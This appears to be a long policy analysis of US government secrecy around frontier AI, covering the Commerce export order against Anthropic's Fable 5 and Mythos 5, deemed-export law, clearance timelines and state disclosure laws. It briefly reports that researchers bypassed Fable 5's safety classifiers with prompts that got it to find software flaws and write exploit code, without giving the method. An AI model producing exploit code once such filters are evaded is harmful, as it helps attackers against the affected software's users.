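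Politicians and policy groups have objected to the administration's approach for different reasons. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led framework, wants oversight in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Senate Democrats called the approach unpredictable (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute described the administration's framework as a de facto licensing regime that officials were making behind closed doors.

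In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, and Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group, which rarely agree about technology. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories argue that more public discussion would help the country keep its lead over China. They ask only for the parameters of the review process, not the contents of the tests.

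A lawsuit may produce more than the letter. On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies for impeding its access to the records, which it had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names the Treasury as a defendant. In a motion filed with the complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order fast processing of its requests, which also cover "GOLD EAGLE", the clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. TechRadar (2026) reports that the group wants the terms of participation, the names of participants, the rules on access to frontier models and the contracts.

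The suit targets unclassified records and does not name the NSA, which runs the benchmark. That is sensible, because the exemption that lets agencies withhold properly classified records doesn't cover an unclassified framework. Agencies would need another exemption, such as the one for confidential business information, and a judge would probably defer to them less on it.

The best argument for confidentiality is that publishing a review would show adversaries what the government checks and what it overlooks. The Next Web makes this argument on the administration's behalf, and TechRadar reports that the White House has defended keeping some aspects of the evaluation confidential. A Semafor columnist offered a less flattering defence, arguing that critics fear the government is hiding something when it doesn't yet have much to hide. In the columnist's view, nobody can certify a model as safe,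 and the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

These arguments are good reasons to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models on published questions and some may involve unfixed flaws. But they are poor reasons to hide how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a hospital becomes a trusted partner, because those details wouldn't help a hacker much. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and there is no clear sign that it has been released since.

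### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received it, for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release.

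Amazon researchers then bypassed the classifiers with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this triggered what followed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited Bloomberg's copy of the letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

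The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States. It did not cover American customers, but they lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and so switched both models off for everyone. A developer that already knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

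*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a credible partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If these results are right, the restrictions did not deny Chinese intelligence anything it could have gained from this particular bypass. But Anthropic chose the tests and had a commercial stake in the results, and officials may have worried less about those few flaws than about what a better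 version of the technique could get the model to do.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability, who in the administration could restore access, what the criteria were, and whether any other AI developer had received a similar letter.

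They had reason to ask, because Commerce does not publish such letters. An "is informed" letter tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and it takes effect at once, without the notice and public comment that precede most regulations. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to particular Chinese buyers. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it. A company that stayed quiet could probably have complied without outsiders knowing why.

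### When using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. Regulation 744.22 lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited this risk to restrict people of every nationality, so even a Canadian nurse needed a licence.

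The order also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents. Companies seldom need a licence for ordinary AI work, because most training methods are not on any list of controlled technologies. A Biden administration rule briefly put some model weights on the list, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

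Two exemptions keep most open science outside the system.

- **Published information:** the export rules generally don't cover technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting how others pass it on.
- **Fundamental research:** they also don't cover the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend to publish, provided they have accepted no limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

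A university group that studies training methods and publishes everything can therefore employ anyone it likes. A frontier AI company usually can't use the research exemption for its algorithmic secrets, because it withholds them for commercial reasons. To use the exemption for published information, it would have to make those secrets public.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exemption for published software, since so many people could use Fable 5. That looks doubtful, because Anthropic let customers send the model questions but never let them download it.

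Anthropic's stronger objection would have been that letting someone use a model exports nothing. A user in Paris gets answers to questions but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Commerce's own export bureau said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the software itself stays where it is. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote access, which suggests it did not think Commerce already had that power.

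Commerce could answer that access can be nearly as good as a copy, because a Chinese company could use it for distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the version that runs on a machine, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make access to a chatbot a deemed export when it doesn't have that effect for ordinary software.

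Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better theory, that a model's answer can itself be the export. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working code for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick restricted whole models, not particular answers, so he would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, raised some of these points in a lawsuit on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Such cases are difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

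### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's staff met almost daily with officials, who lifted the restrictions in two steps. Officials began with Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, because they could name its users. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

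On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after 18 days, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

Anthropic made several concessions in the meantime. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work beside government testers, computing power for their research and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of these promises extended work already under way. Even so, Commerce had compelled Anthropic to provide much of what Executive Order 14409 asks companies to offer voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week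 government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and it told the government who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. As far as is publicly known, nobody sent OpenAI an export order. It may have complied without one because it had spent two weeks watching what happened to Anthropic.

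Anthropic was also an unusual target because it was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The episode is good evidence that Commerce can impose such an order in an evening, but weaker evidence that it would do so to a company the administration liked.

### Distillation and rented chips

Washington took two further steps in the autumn, and neither used classification. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it. The agencies publicly named the companies, presumably because AI companies can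 only block customers they know about.

The second step closed a gap in the chip rules that had let Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce applied this rule to the chips, which are physical goods that must be shipped, so it should have a firmer legal basis than the letter to Anthropic, which treated the use of a model as an export.

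### Classification and export control compared

The company in the earlier example has found a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Commerce could immediately send it a letter forbidding it to share the method with foreigners. The company's Canadian engineer would have to stop working on it, and Commerce would have a good case, since a training method is much closer to the usual meaning of "technology" than a chatbot's answers are. But an American colleague could still explain the method to every other American in the industry, and the company could probably end the restriction altogether by publishing a paper. Classifying the method would require the American colleague to keep quiet too, but the government can't classify it without first owning or controlling it, and it does neither.

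| | Classification | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate for the government's own test results; for a company's work, only after a contract, a purchase or a new law | Hours, by letter to one company |
| Reach | Everyone without a clearance and a need to know, including Americans | Foreign nationals everywhere; Americans too if the company can't tell its users apart |
| Legal risk to the government | Low for its own information, high for private work | Low for chips, moderate for weights and methods, high for remote use of a model |
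| Foreign staff | Nearly all lose access, because non-citizens can rarely get clearances | They need a licence, which Commerce can waive for a whole company at once |
| Publication | Cleared people must keep silent; to stop anyone else, officials need a court order | Published information is mostly exempt |

Commerce restrictions and classification affect foreign staff similarly at first, but very differently after a month. Rozenshtein warned that Lutnick's letter could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and that lasting controls would drive away the foreign talent on which American AI depends. Commerce apparently recognized the problem, since it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions within two weeks. If an agency had classified the model, it could not have exempted them with one sentence in a letter.

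Export controls should make classification of companies' own work less likely, at least for now. Lutnick cited the fear that foreign spies would get hold of the models, which is the kind of risk export law is meant to address. Export controls are also easy to reverse, which matters to an administration that wants American companies to sell AI abroad. If a court eventually decides that remote use is not an export, a bill already in Congress would change the law, and passing it would be far simpler than writing secrecy rules for a whole industry. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared frontier models to nuclear weapons on the day Lutnick lifted the restrictions, but he did not ask for anything like the nuclear secrecy rules.

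Export control can substitute for classification only while officials are mainly worried about foreigners. It would do little to stop an American engineer from posting a dangerous training method online, or a company from publishing the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The unpublished framework would not help either, because it is voluntary and apparently excludes open models. If officials came to fear publication itself, they could only try persuasion or seek a court order, and some would ask Congress for an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act.

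More export control may also produce more ordinary classified information. To decide which models need a licence, officials have to measure what those models can do and judge which foreign agencies want them, and they will classify much of that work. The four House members expected this, since they offered to hear Lutnick's answers in a classified meeting. As companies lend the government more models and engineers, officials will learn more about those models that they can't share with the people who built them.

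A forecaster who started with a one-in-five chance that officials would classify a broad range of what AI companies make and know should therefore lower that estimate somewhat after June 2026. A single case involving an unpopular company doesn't justify a large change. The forecaster should be nearly certain that the government will keep adding to its own secret files on those companies.

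## How quickly could an AI company be brought under classification rules?

An official can classify a document in a minute, but preparing a company to work with classified information takes about eight months if it already has government approval to handle such information, and often a year and a half if it doesn't. The LessWrong exchange on classification was partly about whether the speed of classifying or the time needed to prepare a company matters more.

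The writer who predicted broad classification described it as a legal tool that officials could apply to a company's information first, without changing how the company works, and then spend the following years building the protections. The commenter jbash replied that work on newly classified information is normally supposed to stop until the protections are in place, and that officials may be unwilling to stop work at a leading AI company. jbash added that officials would have to persuade or force the company to take part, find people to run the programme and decide what is secret. The company would then have to reorganise, drop most foreign collaborations, clear and train its staff and alter its buildings, and information would leak while everyone learned the rules. jbash had never done this work and relied partly on gossip, but official figures and contractors' accounts support most of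 this list.

The first writer is right about an agency's own test results, because the agency already has cleared staff and secure networks. A company's training method is different, even where a contract makes it lawful to classify, because hundreds of uncleared engineers may already know it and it sits on ordinary computers. Officials would have to take those engineers off the work or let them continue for months outside the normal rules. If they continued, the classification marking would do little to stop an anonymous leaker, as jbash pointed out, though it could still matter to someone who leaked openly.

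### Approving the company

Private companies handle US secrets under the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993. A Pentagon agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), does most of the vetting. The fullest recent account of vetting delays is MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which the Pentagon funded. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, collected evidence from 105 organisations, nearly all of them contractors or groups that advise or represent contractors. They know how long vetting took, but they also have an interest in blaming DCSA for the delays.

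A company can't apply for a facility clearance, which is a judgement about the company and not its buildings, on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it and show that it needs access to classified information. Before DCSA grants the clearance, the company's key managers need personal clearances, the company has to deal with any foreign influence, and a DCSA representative has to hold an orientation meeting, according to the job-board guide *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. DCSA won't estimate how long this takes because there are too "many variables", an explanation quoted in the companion guide *Getting a Facility Clearance*.

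The contract also needs a form called the DD-254, which sets out what classified access the company will have and how it must protect the material, and a classification guide from the agency. MITRE found that both often arrive late. One contractor wrote the form for its government customer and still went through four to six drafts over weeks or months. A guide for frontier AI would be harder to write, because it would have to separate secret training methods from techniques taught to machine-learning students.

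Foreign ownership causes some of the longest delays. Each company must describe its foreign shareholders, lenders, customers and suppliers on a form that takes an average of 138 hours to complete. DCSA's approval then takes an average of 40 weeks. Contractors told MITRE that a newcomer with significant foreign ownership can wait up to three years for a facility clearance, partly because venture capital funds are reluctant to share details DCSA wants. Several frontier AI companies have raised money from Gulf state funds, so DCSA will probably question them closely.

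Foreign money doesn't disqualify a company. DCSA can accept safeguards, such as American outside directors who oversee security, and can let work begin on interim terms. But interim terms are often stricter than the final ones. One company could not deal with its foreign parent while interim terms were in force, which held up the parent's technology for more than a year. Companies must also report significant changes in foreign ownership within 30 days. At a meeting recorded by the Information Security Oversight Office (2026), an industry representative asked DCSA to extend that deadline. An AI company that raises billions every few months would have to file these reports often.

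DCSA's June plan (DCSA 2026) aims to finish nine in ten facility and foreign-ownership reviews within 14 days and the rest within 30, and to put any safeguards in place in an average of 45 days. The computer system meant to make this possible is due to be fully running by the end of September 2027. Going from 40 weeks to two would be a very large cut, but DCSA has had trouble staffing this work. When GAO, Congress's auditor, held 12 focus groups about one of DCSA's industrial security centres, people in every group described a shortage of staff.

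### Clearing the staff

A company normally can't submit clearance applications for employees other than the key managers until it has its facility clearance. In March, ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported average waits of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for Secret, but those figures left out the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA now counts every case, and ClearanceJobs gives these averages on that basis for industry applicants in April to June 2026, the latest quarter available.

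| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The decision on a clearance now takes longer than the investigation, so adding investigators alone would save less time than one might expect. The figures for clearance times may be imprecise, because GAO has found the government's data too unreliable for proper oversight.

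The queue of pending DCSA investigations has also grown, from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the summer, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). But even 1,200 applicants from one AI company would add less than 1 per cent to that queue. If the White House wanted them cleared first, DCSA could probably do so without delaying other applicants much.

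### Secure rooms and computers

Cleared people who work with the most sensitive intelligence also need an approved sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Companies told MITRE that approval takes from several months to more than a year, and that waits for similarly designed rooms can differ greatly between regional offices. Sharing an existing SCIF should be quicker. Four companies reported an average wait of ten weeks for permission to share, though the longest wait was a year. In one case DCSA refused permission because of a dispute over control of a door, and the company had to build a second secure room in the same building.

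People who analyse test results or adapt a finished model need only an approved room. People who train frontier models need a large data centre, and if the weights and methods are classified, the data centre needs approval to hold them. There is no published timetable for approving a classified training cluster of that size. MITRE's interviews suggest that inspectors who don't know an industry can make expensive demands. One space company reported that it had to refuse a direction to build two launch pads, one for commercial payloads and one for the government's. An AI company might similarly be told to build separate data centres for commercial and government work.

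Several companies would start with some of this in place. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have sold computing services for classified work for years. Anthropic launched its Claude Gov models for classified settings in June 2025, and OpenAI announced a deal in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. None of the frontier developers publishes a count of its cleared employees. These deployments need far fewer cleared employees than a classified research programme would, because the company trains the model in the ordinary way and a small team installs a copy on a secure network.

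### Employees who aren't citizens

Only US citizens can get a normal security clearance. This is stricter than export law, which lets permanent residents work with controlled technology. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to a particular project, but generally only to information the United States would release to that person's country. This exception might cover a British researcher but almost certainly not a Chinese one.

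The share of foreign nationals among researchers at US frontier AI companies is unknown, because the companies don't publish it. The available figures measure related things.

- **Computer scientists:** 59 per cent of those with doctorates who worked in the United States were born abroad, according to a study that Hu reported in the *South China Morning Post*.
- **Students:** an older study by Georgetown's CSET found that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes at US universities were international, and that most stayed after graduating.
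- **Chinese researchers:** the Carnegie Endowment followed a group of leading Chinese AI researchers and found 87 still at US institutions six years later, 41 of them in companies.
- **Visas:** Meta alone received approval for about 6,300 skilled-worker visas in 2025, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

Counting foreign-born staff overstates how many would be unable to get clearances, because many immigrants become citizens. The Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found that 25 of 42 leading American AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder, but some of those founders have been US citizens for decades. Meta's visa approvals are also an imprecise guide, because they cover all kinds of technical work and one person can account for more than one approval. A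 plausible guess is that 30 to 50 per cent of frontier researchers are not citizens, with a lower share among lawyers, salespeople and other staff. Naturalised citizens can get clearances, though having close relatives in China would probably slow the investigation and make a refusal more likely.

### How well companies protect their models now

In 2024 RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, published five security levels for protecting model weights. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop modest efforts by professional hackers. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their highest-priority operations.

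Google, one of the world's richest companies, stated in its 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 that its security was in line with level 2, according to AI Frontiers. That is three levels below what it would need against a determined Chinese operation, though Google may have improved since. Other companies have had security lapses without facing such an operation. In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's models.

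According to AI Frontiers, level 5 is too expensive for any single company. It could require networks with no outside connection, which slow research and put off people used to Silicon Valley's openness. A government would want much the same measures around Top Secret weights, so a classification order would leave the company with most of that work still to do. The company would also struggle to keep selling the model to the public over the internet, because the computers running it would have to stay offline.

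### A worked example with 2,000 employees

The estimate is for a hypothetical AI company that has 2,000 employees, some foreign investors and no facility clearance, and that an agency sponsors for one on 1 January 2027.

- The facility clearance takes 40 weeks, MITRE's average for foreign-ownership reviews, and the key managers get their clearances in that time.
- Everyone in scope needs Top Secret, which takes the current average of 243 days.
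- The company can submit 100 applications a month.
- In the broad case, 30 per cent of the people in scope aren't citizens. A tenth of the citizens refuse to apply, and 5 per cent of applicants fail or give up.

A company with 2,000 staff can choose willing citizens for the posts in scope if there are only 100 of them (5 per cent), but if there are 1,200 (60 per cent), it has to use most of its existing staff, whether or not they are citizens or willing.

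| | 5 per cent in scope | 60 per cent in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 1,200 |
| Non-citizens | 0 | 360 |
| Citizens who refuse | 0 | 84 |
| Applicants who fail or give up | 5 | 38 |
| People who can't do the classified work | 5 | 482 |
| Last batch cleared, starting without a facility clearance | June 2028 | January 2029 |
| Last batch cleared, starting with one | September 2027 | April 2028 |

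The narrow case takes 280 days for the company and another 243 for its staff, or 523 in all. The broad case has 756 applicants, so the company submits its eighth and last batch seven months after the first. These times are for an average applicant in the last batch, so some people will wait longer.

The company could easily replace five people, but losing 482 of the 1,200 people in scope would be a disaster. The number lost depends mostly on the share who are non-citizens, and far less on the failure rate. If 20 per cent were non-citizens, the company would lose 379 people, and at 45 per cent it would lose 636.

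A narrow order can also be riskier than the number of people it covers suggests. Suppose officials classified only the core training methods, and 300 researchers, or 15 per cent of the company, knew them. If 45 per cent of those researchers weren't citizens, the same assumptions would leave about 141 of the 300 able to continue. Algorithmic secrets are harder to classify than test results or a special government version of a model because the company can't choose who already knows them.

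### What could change the timetable

Interim clearances would save the most time. DCSA can grant one after early checks, and the holder can see most information at that level while the investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a recent government-wide average of 24 days for a preliminary decision on people in high-risk posts. Such a decision lets a person start work but doesn't by itself give access to classified information, so the figure only suggests how fast the early checks can go. Interim clearances are riskier, though, and intelligence agencies are often unwilling to rely on them for their most closely held material.

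The process would also be faster if the government met its targets. The council's target for a complete high-risk case is 75 days, and DCSA's own targets are 30 days for a slower company review and 45 for safeguards. If DCSA met all three, the narrow case would take 150 days instead of 523. Agencies can also help vet a willing company's staff under NSPM-11, though none of this would make a non-citizen eligible.

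The company can avoid much of the disruption by putting its 100 cleared people in a separate unit, with their own offices and network, while everyone else carries on as before. Contractors have worked this way for decades. jbash warns that a small classified group tends to have little influence on the rest of the organisation and struggles to maintain its own security. In an AI company, the other 1,900 people might also rediscover in unclassified work what the unit was keeping secret.

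In a war, officials could bend almost any of these rules. In July 1943, General Leslie Groves ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer over the objections of security officers, months after Oppenheimer had started running the Los Alamos laboratory. The Manhattan Project also accepted British scientists on their government's assurances, including Klaus Fuchs, who was passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. A president who feared losing a war over Taiwan might accept a similar risk of espionage to keep a few hundred foreign researchers at work.

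Outside wartime, getting the company's consent could take longer than getting any clearance. Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated for months over Anthropic's two limits without agreeing, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). An agency can replace a supplier this way, but it can't replace a company whose own discoveries it wants to keep secret.

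Investors and rivals would make consent harder still. Shareholders invested in a company that sells worldwide, and broad classification would close off much of that market. The 482 people who lost their work would be among the most sought-after in the industry, and competitors in London, Paris or Beijing could hire many of them and gain their knowledge.

### What is feasible by 2028

Every frontier AI company in the United States could have a security-cleared unit of about 5 per cent of its staff by the end of 2028, if the companies agreed and government agencies sponsored them soon. Companies that already have facility clearances could do it in 2027. These units could handle the NSA's test results, unfixed software flaws, and models adapted for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. They could also handle a separate set of model weights that the company never meant to sell, if they had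 access to an approved data centre.

Classifying the work of 60 per cent of a company by then is not realistic in peacetime. A company with a facility clearance could in theory finish the paperwork by spring 2028, but it would lose about two-fifths of the people affected and would still need secure offices for the more than 700 who remained, plus a classified place to train its models. Construction and approval could easily run into 2029 or 2030. Classifying the core training methods falls between these cases in difficulty. A company could clear the citizens who know them by 2028, but having to exclude everyone else might leave it without a team able to build the next model.

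## What would classification do to the flow of information from AI companies?

Requiring security clearances for an AI company's core research would cause the company to lose staff and would cut off information that outsiders now receive. How much information would be lost depends on how much the companies disclose today, and they already withhold a good deal.

### What leaves the companies now

AI companies publish research papers, but they disclose less than they once did about how they train their best models. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. Companies usually also release a system card with a major new model, which describes the model's abilities, the tests for dangerous ones and the safeguards. Some companies let outside organisations evaluate their models. Listed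 companies have to report material risks to investors, and employees occasionally speak out.

State law now requires some disclosure too. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. With each new frontier model, the developer must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. This may be the only regular report on unreleased models that any government receives by law, but the public can't request it because the law exempts it from public-records rules.

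New York and Illinois have followed with laws similar enough that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three as a de facto national standard.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
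| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

These safety laws miss some events that matter a great deal to security agencies. In California, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a company discovered that Chinese spies had copied its best model without hurting anyone, it would not have to report the theft under that part of the law. The California law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so it would not apply to a very capable model trained with less computing power.

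### How much companies already withhold

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, gave the best public view of the gap in November 2026. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

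Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

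An earlier document shows how a public version can leave out important information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and described exceeding two as plausible. The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would have worried less. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). METR could correct the public impression only because Anthropic had let it read the private version.

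Redactions don't always matter so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR reported that, except where noted, nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions. The report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave. Evidence of misbehaviour is embarrassing, but it probably helps a competitor less than evidence of how a company has doubled its research speed.

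Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. The company refused on 4 December. Its UK head accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

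All of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, which a company can relax at any time. If an agency had lawfully classified the same evidence, Anthropic could not have shown it to METR's staff unless they held clearances and the agency agreed they needed it. Byrne would have needed the government's permission, and government reviewers would have decided what METR could publish and possibly whether it could mention the gaps.

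### The public and academic researchers

The public would probably first notice classification in system cards, which would contain less about hacking and weapons. A company could still publish its own test results, but these are hard to separate from the government's results. An employee who writes the system card after seeing the NSA's assessment of the model could reveal that assessment just by choosing which of the company's own tests to mention, so a cautious lawyer would tell the employee to leave the whole subject out.

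A 1985 directive from President Reagan gives university researchers some protection. Under it, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and when security requires control, the government should use classification. But most academics who study frontier AI need access to models and to the companies' findings more than they need protection for their own results. Most of them couldn't see classified findings, especially the many graduate students who aren't US citizens.

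Researchers can learn a lot about a secret system if they are allowed to use it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a classified NSA cipher while letting the government recover the keys. Five outside experts examined the cipher at the government's invitation and found nothing wrong with it. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who had no access to the cipher's design, experimented with a device that used the same system and found a way to stop the government from recovering the keys. Much AI safety research similarly involves questioning a finished model and studying its answers. This work could continue if officials classified training methods but left the models on sale. Research that examines a model's internal workings needs the weights, so outsiders would have to rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

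### State regulators and auditors

State laws on frontier AI already allow for federal secrecy. California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Illinois has much the same rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company with classified work could therefore publish a heavily redacted report without breaking either law.

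California's redaction clause covers only documents that a company publishes, not the incident reports and quarterly summaries it sends privately to the state. Federal secrecy rules would still stop a company from putting classified details in those. Some state officials hold clearances, usually at the Secret level, under a federal programme that President Obama set up in 2010 for sharing security information with states and businesses. An emergency office is likely to have a few cleared officials. The attorney general's lawyers who would have to prove a violation are less likely to have clearances, and they couldn't use classified information in open court anyway.

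California's law also has a gap unrelated to classification. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government," so a developer need not assess the danger from the US military's lawful use of its model.

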